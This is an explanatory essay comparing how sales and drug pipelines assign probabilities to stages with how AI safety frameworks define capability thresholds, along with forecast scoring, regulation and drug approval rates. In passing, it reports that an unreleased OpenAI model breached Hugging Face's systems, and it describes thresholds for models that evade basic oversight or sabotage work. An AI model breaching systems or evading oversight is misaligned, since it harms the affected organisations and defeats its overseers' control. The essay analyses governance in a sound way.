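# Stage Probabilities in Drug and Sales Pipelines, and Capability Thresholds in AI Safety Frameworks

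## What does it mean to give a stage a probability?

A business pipeline is the set of deals or projects an organisation has under way, sorted by how far each has progressed. Sales teams sort deals into stages such as first contact, proposal and negotiation. Drug developers sort candidate medicines by phase of clinical trial: small phase I studies of safety, phase II studies that look for an effect and a dose, and large phase III studies to confirm the effect. People in both fields commonly assign a probability to each stage, such as 60% for every deal in negotiation, and use it to forecast revenue or decide what to fund.

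Companies that build the most advanced AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, similarly define levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help an unskilled person make a chemical weapon. They commit to stronger safeguards once a model reaches such a level, but they usually don't state how probable harm is at each one.

Stages are a fixed sequence of categories that a deal, a drug candidate or a project passes through. A gate is the decision point between two stages, where someone advances the project, holds it or stops it. A stage probability is the single probability that a forecaster gives to everything in a stage. It can be the probability of final success or of reaching the next stage.

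The terms "stage" and "gate" come from product development. Robert Cooper's *Stage-gate systems* (1990) presented the method to managers as a new tool, though a later article by Cooper called it the second generation, after a 1960s process modelled on NASA's. In *The Stage-Gate Model*, which also promotes a trademarked product, Cooper has senior managers meet before each of five stages to choose between go, kill, hold and recycle. Spending rises from stage to stage as managers learn more about the project. Each meeting produces a decision, so anyone who wants a probability has to count what happened to earlier projects or guess.

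### One project and three gates

Take an invented project, a new kind of battery, which has to pass a prototype test, a field trial and a launch review. Of the firm's earlier projects, half passed the prototype test. Of those, 30% passed the field trial, and of the ones still left 60% passed the launch review. The battery's chance of getting all the way through is then

P(prototype) × P(trial | prototype) × P(launch | prototype and trial) = 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.09

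where the vertical bar means "given". In whole projects: 1,000 start, 500 survive the first gate, 150 the second and 90 the third. As the battery passes its gates, its chance of final success climbs from 9% to 18%, then to 60%, and ends at certainty. After the prototype test it has two correct numbers at once, 30% for the next gate and 18% for the whole course, so a stage probability is useless until its owner says which of the two it is.

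Each factor has to be conditional on passing the earlier gates. If the firm had sent all 1,000 projects straight to the launch review and 200 had passed, the review's pass rate would have been 0.2. Using that rate in the chain would give 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03, a third of the right answer. Many of the weak projects that failed the review would already have been dropped at the first two gates, so multiplying by 0.2 counts their failure twice.

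An error of that size can reverse a decision. Drug firms use the probability of success to calculate a project's expected value, which is roughly that probability times the value of the rewards, minus the costs. With rewards of $500 million and costs of $30 million, the battery's expected value is $15 million at a 9% probability of success and -$15 million at 3%.

*Improving the assessment of the probability of success* (Hampson, Bornkamp and colleagues, 2021) describes a real chain of this kind, which the drug company Novartis developed for drugs at the end of phase II. Such a drug still has three hurdles to clear. It must work in every phase III trial without a side effect bad enough to end the programme, regulators must approve it, and its effects must be large enough for health systems to pay for it. The probability of clearing the first hurdle is the probability that the drug works multiplied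 by the probability that it has no such side effect, given that it works.

The second factor was hard to estimate because industry records usually list only one main reason for each failure, so they don't show how often poor efficacy and poor safety occur together. Hampson and colleagues therefore treated the two as independent and used the unconditional probability of avoiding a ruinous side effect. They expect this estimate to be cautious. Serious side effects make patients drop out or switch treatment, which dilutes the measured benefit, so a drug that has shown a benefit is less likely than average to have an undetected safety problem.

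### Order, frequency and judgement

A reader can learn from the label "phase III" that a drug has got further than one in phase II, but not how much more likely it is to succeed. Sanders (1963), a meteorologist, drew the same distinction in weather forecasting. A forecaster first sorts cases into ordered categories and then assigns each category a probability, and can do the first well but the second badly.

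A stage's probability can be an observed frequency, such as 90 successes among 150 projects that reached the stage, or it can be someone's judgement about a single project. In practice, people mix the two. According to Hampson and colleagues, a drug company may start from the industry's success rate at a given milestone and let the project team adjust it up or down based on what the team knows about its drug. They object that these adjustments are open to bias and inconsistent across teams.

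Even their more careful method needs a judgement when there are no cases to count. Among cancer programmes that failed in phase III, they found none whose failure was recorded as directly due to safety. They entered 1% instead of zero so as not to rule the event out. That seems sensible, but the 1% appears in a list of frequencies, and someone who saw it on a slide could not tell that it wasn't based on any observed cases.

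Sales forecasts run into the same confusion. *Stop Asking Salespeople to Estimate Probabilities in Their Forecast Process!*, from the research and advisory firm Forrester, describes a hypothetical deal that a salesperson has marked both 30% and "commit", a category meaning that the deal should close on time. A manager has to call to find out which label to believe. Forrester recommends that sales operations staff calculate probabilities over a large set of deals and not apply them to single large ones. If a company counts 40% of a $1,000,000 deal in its forecast and the deal falls through, the forecast is $400,000 too high.

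The arithmetic supports Forrester. A single deal of that size brings in either $1 million or nothing, never the $400,000 average. For a hundred independent deals, each with a true 40% chance of closing, the expected total is $40 million, and the actual total typically misses it by about $5 million, or an eighth. So the 40% can be useful to the sales department even if it is close to useless to the person handling one deal.

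Giving a probability to a single case raises a further difficulty, which philosophers call the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of past cases from which someone takes a frequency. A phase III cancer drug from a small company belongs to the classes of phase III drugs, cancer drugs and small companies' drugs, and each class may have a different success rate. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, illustrate the problem with life insurance. An insurer who wants the chance that Alice will die within a year has to look at people like her. No one is like her in every respect, so the insurer has to choose which differences to ignore, and finite data do not settle that choice.

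Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions. If two models disagree about a large number of people, those people form a reference class, and their outcomes will show that at least one of the models was wrong about the group. A prediction about one person or one drug can't be checked this way because there is no group to observe.

### Checking the numbers against what happened

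Once outcomes are known, forecasts can be checked separately for calibration and resolution. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982) gives the example of a weather forecaster who says 0.6 on many days and sees rain on 60% of them. Resolution is the degree to which the forecasts separate cases that turn out differently. The Brier score combines the two. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 means perfect foresight, and a score of 1 means being certain and wrong every time.

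Suppose that six out of twenty projects succeed, and that Ann and Ben have each forecast all twenty.

- Ann gives every project 0.3. Her score is (6 × 0.7² + 14 × 0.3²) / 20 = 0.21.
- Ben gives 0.5 to ten projects, of which five succeed, and 0.1 to the other ten, of which one succeeds. His score is (10 × 0.5² + 1 × 0.9² + 9 × 0.1²) / 20 = 0.17.

Both are perfectly calibrated. Ben does better because he can tell the projects apart to some extent, and Ann cannot. The score splits up exactly, in a form that Yates credits to the meteorologist Allan Murphy:

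Brier score = p(1 − p) + calibration error − resolution

Here p is the overall success rate, or base rate. The calibration error is the average squared gap between each forecast and the success rate of the cases that received it. The resolution is the average squared gap between those success rates and p. When p is 0.3, the first term is 0.21, which is Ann's whole score. Ben's resolution lowers his score by 0.04.

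Suppose Cara sorts the projects exactly as Ben does, but says 0.9 where he says 0.5 and 0.5 where he says 0.1. Her calibration error is 0.16 and her score is 0.33, worse than Ann's, although she knows more than Ann. Someone who has her track record can correct this by relabeling her 0.9 as 0.5 and her 0.5 as 0.1, but relabeling would not help Ann. The weather researchers Zhu and Ebert state the general rule that statistical correction after the fact can repair calibration but cannot improve resolution. A firm with records of past outcomes can therefore fix bad stage probabilities, provided its stages separate projects that are more likely to succeed from those that are less likely.

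Brier (1950) introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted a measure that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs. His example uses ten real forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. Brier counted the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his scale runs to 2. On the modern scale, which halves his figures, the forecaster scored 0.095, and someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21. He also warned that forecasts can match observed frequencies well without being useful. Ann's forecasts match perfectly, but they would not help a manager choose between two projects.

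The first term depends on the base rate and not on the forecaster, so scores from populations with different base rates are not directly comparable. Yates describes two diagnosticians, one scoring 0.13 on patients of whom 10% were ill and the other 0.23 on patients of whom 45% were. The first did worse than a constant forecast of 10%, which would have scored 0.09, while the second did better than a constant forecast of 45%, which would have scored about 0.25. The first diagnostician still has the score that looks better, because lower scores are better.

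Scores can also mislead when events are rare. If something happens once in a thousand cases, a forecaster who always says "never" scores 0.001, which is nearly perfect, even though the forecasts don't help identify the case in which it will happen. Sanders found that even inexperienced forecasters at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed skill, except with events that occur very rarely or nearly always.

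### Thresholds for AI models

AI developers set their thresholds in advance, and the thresholds differ in what they measure. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares three main kinds. It is a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI.

A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of calculation used to train a model. Compute is easy to measure, and more of it has generally meant more ability. The Forum recommends the threshold only as a first filter, since a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports a dispute over a cutoff of 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what the article associates with leading models. Yet most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026,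 including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10²⁶, according to company statements relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Apparently a developer can reach the frontier with about a tenth of the compute the article suggests, which is a problem for any rule that infers ability from compute.

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer says further safeguards or scrutiny are needed. The Forum's example is a model that can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Most companies use thresholds of this kind, though their exact wording varies, because ability is a better guide to harm than compute is, and is easier to measure than harm itself. These thresholds don't take into account who will have the model or what they will do with it.

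A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm itself. Aviation regulators use risk thresholds, such as a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and they have long flight records and a good understanding of how aircraft fail. The Forum thinks frontier AI lacks both and judges risk thresholds hard to apply to it for now.

OpenAI has recently proposed common limits based partly on another measure, pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model predicts text after the first phase of its training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responds on behalf of Anthropic that loss is useful for research but has drawbacks as a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on the later phase in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems, so two models with equal loss may differ a good deal in what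 they can do.

Of all these, only the risk threshold includes a probability. The others only mark places in an order, as "phase III" does before anyone has counted approvals. A drug that passes a gate is more likely to reach the outcome its developer wants, whereas a model that crosses a capability threshold is closer to an outcome that everybody wants to avoid. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) says that reaching the capability does not guarantee harm, but marks the start of a phase of heightened risk, in which the developer has to show that its safeguards are good enough before going on.

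That response complicates any later count. An AI developer reacts to a crossed threshold by trying to prevent the harm, whereas a drug company does not react to a successful trial by trying to make approval less likely. A record of what followed would therefore show how often models with safeguards led to harm, and would be little help in estimating the rate for models without them. Little such record exists anyway. The Frontier Model Forum notes that estimates of AI risk are mostly qualitative, and that where numbers exist they often come from consulting experts and not from historical data. A sales manager who doubts a 40% probability can check past deals, but there may be no comparable record for a capability threshold, and it is not obvious what could replace one. This leaves open when a capability level can be read as a probability.

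## How do AI safety frameworks turn test results into levels?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out which dangerous abilities it looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google's the Frontier Safety Framework. All three companies turn test results into levels in roughly the same way. They work out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, describe the ability it would need, test for that ability, judge whether the model has it, and, if it does, apply the safeguards they have tied to that ability.

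### From a threat to a threshold

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts from the main paths by which a model could lead to severe harm. It then defines a Critical Capability Level, its name for a capability threshold, as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow such a path. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" in a set of reference scenarios. Uplift is how much more a person can accomplish with a model's help than without it, and Google uses a world without generative AI as the baseline.

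Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains four thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and use weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". It crosses the higher one if it can replace scarce experts. A team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could then develop and spread a new weapon, with effects at least as bad as COVID-19, without recruiting any of the few hundred specialists with the skills it would otherwise need. The other two thresholds concern AI systems that could sabotage the important work people trust them with, and systems that automate research.

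OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* restates the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets it if, given suitable tools and access, it can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to use them to break into a wide range of well-defended systems, all without human direction. OpenAI can check much of this by giving a model well-protected test systems to attack. Google's weapons threshold is harder to check because it also depends on who would use the model and how much harm they would then do, which can't be settled by testing the model alone.

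All three companies also have a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and some of the definitions contain numbers. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation. In the company's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, which gives a ninefold improvement. At double the pace, two years of progress would happen in one, which gives an improvement of 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

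*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes a different figure from OpenAI. OpenAI's condition is that a new generation of model arrives in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that this pace is sustained for several months. Google's condition is only that progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". If AI tripled the pace of progress, Anthropic might declare its threshold crossed, OpenAI's condition would still not be met, and Google would have to decide whether tripling counts as "substantially accelerating".

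Even a threshold with a number in it can be hard to apply. Anthropic has reworded its research threshold twice since February 2026. In April it explained that it meant the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. In July it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace flat. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Someone also has to judge how much of any acceleration comes from automation and how much from extra staff or computing power.

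### From a test score to a judgement

Before Google releases a new frontier model outside the company, it runs what it calls early warning evaluations. It tries to give the model extra software and computing time in these tests, so that the results reflect what outsiders could eventually get the model to do. Google also sets alert thresholds, which can draw on test results and expert opinion. An alert is meant to go off when a model might reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment.

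An alert threshold is a kind of evaluation milestone, which is a test result or set of results that people treat as a sign that a model has reached or is nearing a capability threshold. A model can pass the milestone and still be some way from the capability threshold. After an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to that threshold, with outside experts if needed. If it finds that the model is still distant and the risk is acceptable, it may change the alert threshold. That seems reasonable when a test proves too easy, but it means that no fixed rule connects the score to the level.

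Anthropic did try to fix such a rule in advance. The first version of its policy, from 2023, relied on prespecified evaluations and called for a buffer large enough that developers could scale a model up sixfold before it reached a dangerous level. In 2024 Anthropic replaced the prespecified tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough from the threshold. It reasoned that tests chosen early could miss new dangers or indicate danger too soon, and that nobody could yet say with confidence how big the buffer should be. In its notes on the change, Anthropic conceded that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer. In the current version, it says it cannot specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed the threshold.

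A company that wants to go ahead without further safeguards therefore needs a rule-out, a judgement that there is enough evidence to say a model has not reached a threshold. If Google judges that a model has reached none of the levels, it deems the model's risk acceptable for further development and release. The result is the same whether the evaluator is barely convinced or nearly certain.

The people who make these judgements are mostly insiders. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must approve the decision if it rests heavily on the argument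 that other companies' models already create similar risks. Google refers to "the appropriate governance function" and says its assessments will often be partly subjective. These processes resemble Cooper's gate meetings, where senior managers hear the evidence and decide what happens to a project.

### From a level to a response

OpenAI's two levels differ in when safeguards must be ready. The company does not release a model that has reached High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI did not at first specify how it would respond to Critical capabilities, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the AI Lab Watch blog. The responses to High also vary by danger. A High rating for biology and chemistry triggers security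 controls and, for outside release, protection against misuse, while a High rating for AI self-improvement triggers only security controls.

For each Critical Capability Level, Google recommends a level of security against model theft, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. It recommends "level 2+" for weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation, level 3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that can fully automate it. Before releasing a model at a Critical Capability Level, Google also prepares a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. Google may accept weaker security than it recommends if other companies protect similarly capable models no better, or if it thinks publishing the model would do more good than harm.

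Anthropic now separates what it will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk "below acceptable levels". In the 2026 version, it still recommends a strong argument for safety at each threshold, but says it cannot unconditionally commit to following its recommendations for the industry. It argues that the world could end up less safe if it paused while developers with weaker protections continued. It does promise to delay development as needed in some situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon.

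This argument is somewhat persuasive, because the danger to the public depends on every developer, not just the most careful one. It also makes it harder to predict what Anthropic will do when a model crosses a threshold. In 2025, knowing about the crossing was enough to tell roughly what the company had to do next, but in 2026 a prediction would also require knowing where its competitors stood.

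### How the number of levels has changed

The three companies have revised their levels in different directions. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped its Low and Medium levels and kept High and Critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues against the change because the lower levels had helped people think about how capable a model was, on a scale from no danger to critical. An outsider could have watched a model go from Low to Medium before it reached a level at which OpenAI had to act. The commentary accepts that the two levels no longer affected any decision, since every model was at least Low, any decent model was by then at least Medium, and everyone agreed that a Medium model was fine to release.

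In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels to its framework, which are meant to capture "significant" risks that may appear at lower capabilities than "severe" ones. One level covers weapons that could cause significant but not severe harm, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the second level when it understands its circumstances and can get around basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. This threshold is unusual because a model could reach it either by becoming more capable or because the tests are too weak to rule out the risk.

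Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed levels. In 2023 it used the term AI Safety Levels (ASLs) for both models and the safeguards they required, and in 2024 it restricted the term to safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next level by the time it had models at the current one, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Its February 2026 rewrite dropped the escalating tiers for future models. Anthropic had found a fixed list of controls for each tier "overly rigid" and preferred to ask what argument a developer should be able to make. It still uses the old name for safeguards already in place, such as "ASL-3 protections".

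Anthropic's difficulty with its ladder matters for any comparison with drug development. Drug phases form a single sequence, so anyone who knows a drug is in phase III knows which tests it has already been through. AI capabilities don't develop in a single sequence. A model could cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research but not the one for novel weapons, or the other way round. Counting what happened to "models at level 3" would mix up different dangers, and their average probably wouldn't mean much.

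| Company | Version in force, December 2026 | Levels | What they replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4 (July 2026) | Four separate thresholds | Escalating AI Safety Levels |
| OpenAI | 2 (April 2025) | High and Critical | Low, Medium, High and Critical |
| Google | 3.1 (April 2026) | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels | Critical Capability Levels only |

Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December 2026, still listed version 3.4 as the newest, and Google's latest appears to be 3.1. OpenAI's framework is the least settled of the three. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. The announcement came after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI's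 *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the change more mildly, saying the company would "evolve" the framework to bring its monitoring, alignment and security measures together across training and deployment.

As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement. On 1 September it was still rating a new model under the existing framework. Later that month, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it wanted structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continued, and that it was working on a framework to codify such practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, arranges safeguards by phase of a model's life. OpenAI contains models in isolated test environments during research, tests and monitors them closely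 when its own staff use them, and guards against large-scale misuse once they are public. These phases look much more like pipeline stages than High and Critical do, because they come in a natural order.

### The missing probability

None of the three companies gives a probability of harm for any of its levels. They describe the levels in words, and some of those words, such as Google's "expected harm", are vague without a number. Expected harm usually means the probability of each possible harm multiplied by its size, added up over all of them. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths and a 1 in 10 chance of 10,000 deaths both come to 1,000 expected deaths, though a government might prepare for them very differently. Google doesn't say how much additional expected harm it takes to reach the level, or which probabilities to use.

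Anthropic recommends that developers argue that people with access to their models "will not become significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. This standard is relative and doesn't specify a starting probability. A doubling, for example, could be a rise from 1 in a million to 2 in a million or from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, but they could not tell what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept. When Anthropic introduced its regular Risk Reports in February 2026, it said they would quantify risk, but the headings of its *Risk Report* (2026) describe likelihood with phrases such as "very unlikely".

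The companies have reasonable grounds for not publishing a single probability for each level. Google lists several factors that affect the risk that remains after safeguards, including how well the safeguards work, how widely it releases the model, what other public models can do and how often people have attempted misuse. The same model could pose little risk in a small private trial and considerably more in a public release, without any change in its level. Giving both cases the same probability would ignore that difference, just as assigning 60% to every sales deal in negotiation ignores differences between customers.

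But that is a reason to estimate the probability separately for each release, not to leave it out. A company that calls the remaining risk "acceptable" has compared it with some limit, even if only roughly. Unless it states the limit, outsiders can't tell whether it applied the same one last year.

### How outside graders scored the frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, published scores for the frameworks of twelve AI companies. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. The criteria came from a proposal for AI risk management that draws on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the areas and another did it for governance, then two more checked every score for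 consistency. A company could score from 0%, for no mention, to 100% on each criterion, and a phrase like "we may consider" scored lower than "we will".

Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google scored 20%, and the median company scored 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%. In the area that includes risk tolerance, the median was 17% and the best score was OpenAI's 28%. A company that copied all the best provisions in that area would have scored 39%, the lowest such figure of the four areas.

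Risk tolerance is the maximum risk that a company is willing to accept. Meta scored 22% on the criteria for setting one, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and nearly all the rest scored below 10%. Meta scored highest because it describes the outcomes it wants to prevent for each type of danger, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. For misuse, xAI specifies harm of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Stelling and colleagues found that no company expressed its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. No company gave a measurable standard for its protections against misuse, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass them succeed.

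The overall percentages call for some caution. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, and they graded what companies had written down, not how good the commitments were or whether anyone kept them. A company could presumably score higher by declaring a tolerance of one in a million per year without any evidence that it could measure such a risk. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of the company G42, which came third. But the finding about missing probabilities doesn't depend on how the criteria were weighted, because it only requires reading the documents.

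Some of the scores are also out of date, because the graders used Anthropic's version 2.2, from before the rewrite, and a Google framework without Tracked Capability Levels. They marked Google down for having no criteria for acceptable risk from misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Google's 2026 version includes criteria, but no number. Google may accept the risk if safeguards have reduced it to "an acceptable level", or if the model is "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

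### What the law requires

Under two sets of rules, such frameworks are no longer entirely voluntary. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that also covers internal use of their models. They must describe how they define and assess the thresholds they use to determine whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and these may include several tiers. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as one.

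The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Act gives no figure for how probable the harm must be for the risk to count as "material", and it leaves the choice of thresholds to the developer.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, meaning dangers large enough to affect society as a whole. A company can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice and giving its framework to the EU's AI Office. The Code goes further than SB 53 on acceptable risk by requiring signatories to set criteria for deciding whether each systemic risk is acceptable, normally through measurable risk tiers defined by a model's capabilities. Signatories must also estimate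 the probability and severity of harm, but may do so in words. Like SB 53, the Code does not set a maximum probability of harm for all companies.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets these obligations. One section covers how OpenAI decides whether systemic risk is acceptable, and another sets out risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, so it now has two sets of tiers.

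### A continuous scale of capability

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human abilities. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on the site ai-today.org, a developer would have to show at each limit that it had adequate safeguards before going further. The limits could move as confidence in safety improved and as people's capabilities grew. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, and that under shared rules each company would know what the others have to do. It wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but it has left open where the first limit lies and how a developer would pass.

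To judge when a model has reached a limit, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns probabilities to what might come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that it gave to the words that actually came next, then for a passage of N words

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

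(Models work with fragments of words, but the calculation is the same.) Suppose a passage has two words, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The model's perplexity on the passage is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. The quantity inside the brackets is the model's average loss on the passage, so a limit on perplexity is also a limit on loss.

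Such a measure is attractive because it doesn't depend on a committee's reading of words like "substantially". If the limit were 4, everyone could see that a model at 4.1 was close to it and a model at 6 was not, provided the companies used the same passages and divided them in the same way. The High and Critical levels don't provide this kind of warning that a model is close to a limit.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued against relying on it as a limit. He thinks that, besides missing what models learn in later training, it would be easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company close to the limit could stop improving its model's text prediction and spend the money on reinforcement learning instead. The model would get better at writing code, and perhaps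 at breaking into computers, while its perplexity stayed the same.

Even a score without these faults would measure capability, not risk. If one model has a perplexity of 6 and its successor has a perplexity of 5, the successor predicts text better, but no one can tell from the scores alone how much more likely it is to contribute to a catastrophe. Estimating that would require records of what happened with many models at each score, and no such records exist. The score also doesn't account for safeguards, so two copies of a model could have the same perplexity even if one was released with strong protections against misuse and the other with none.

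## How well do stage probabilities predict drug approvals?

Drug development is a good place to test stage probabilities because a regulator makes a clear final decision on each drug, and US law has required companies to register their clinical trials since 2007. But researchers disagree about the likelihood of approval, the probability that regulators eventually approve a drug candidate in a given phase. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) found earlier estimates from below 7% to above 25% for drugs entering phase I. Much of that range comes from differences in what researchers count as a drug and how they treat unfinished programmes.

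### Multiplying the phases

One of the lowest estimates is in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), a white paper from Citeline, the company that sells the database behind it. The database covered 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023. A programme is one drug for one disease, so a drug that a company tests against both asthma and eczema counts twice. Of the programmes that left phase I, 47.3% went on to phase II. The rate was 28.0% from phase II to phase III and 55.0% from phase III to an application for approval, and regulators approved 91.8% of applications. The likelihood of approval from phase I is therefore

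0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 = 0.067

If 10,000 programmes started, 4,730 would reach phase II, 1,324 would reach phase III, companies would apply for approval of 728, and regulators would approve 669. A programme's chance of approval rises to 14% when it enters phase II, 50% when it enters phase III and 92% when the company applies.

The 6.7% combines success rates from each phase during those ten years, rather than tracking one group of drugs from phase I to approval. A drug takes 10.5 years on average to get from phase I to approval, according to the trade association BIO, so most of the drugs that left phase I in those ten years were not the ones that regulators approved in the same period. Life expectancy is calculated in a similar way, by combining one year's death rates at every age.

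An earlier report from the same database, BIO's *Clinical Development Success Rates 2006-2015* (2016), gives the formula for each phase:

success rate = advanced / (advanced + suspended)

The formula leaves out programmes still in progress. If companies have 100 drugs in phase II, and have advanced 30, suspended 30 and not yet decided about 40, the formula gives 50%, but the final rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The formula is accurate only if slow programmes advance as often as quick ones, and they may not. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, found that phase II trials ended about eight months earlier when the drug went no further than when it advanced. In phase III, unsuccessful trials ended about three months later than successful ones. Some failures also go unannounced. BIO suspects that its phase I rate is too high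 because large companies may consider an early failure too minor to report.

How unfinished programmes are counted can greatly change an estimate when the sample is young. *Factors Affecting Combination Trial Success (FACTS)* surveyed the leaders of early trials of drug combinations and got usable answers about 113 of them. Regulators had approved two of the 113 combinations, or 1.8%. Treating unfinished programmes as unresolved, not as failures, raised the estimated rate of eventual success to 12.4%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0% to 25.5%, although the two approvals had already ruled out zero.

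### Why careful counts disagree

Wong and colleagues estimated the likelihood of approval at 6.9% by one method and 13.8% by another, using the same 406,038 records on 21,143 compounds, covering 2000 to 2015.

The lower figure comes from the phase-by-phase method, which multiplies observed transition rates, as Chancellor and BIO do. The higher one comes from the path-by-path method, which traces each programme through the phases. Many paths have gaps. For example, a drug may have records for phases I and III but none for phase II. The path-by-path method assumes that this drug passed phase II and adds it to both the successes and the total. Suppose 100 programmes have records of a finished phase II, 30 of them advanced, and another 50 programmes appear in phase III with no phase II record. The phase II success rate is then 30/100, or 30%, by the phase-by-phase method and 80/150, or 53%, by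 the path-by-path method.

The correction makes sense, since a drug in phase III has evidently got past phase II (or had early results so good that the company skipped it). But it relies on records of later trials, so it misses any drug that failed in its first trial if nobody recorded that trial. The method finds missing successes more easily than missing failures, and 13.8% may therefore be too high. Wong and colleagues think their records are complete enough for this not to matter much, because medical journals and regulators had made trial registration nearly compulsory in most of the years they studied.

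They also assume that a programme has failed if there is no further reported activity within 360 days of the end of a phase I trial, 540 days for phase II or 900 days for phase III.

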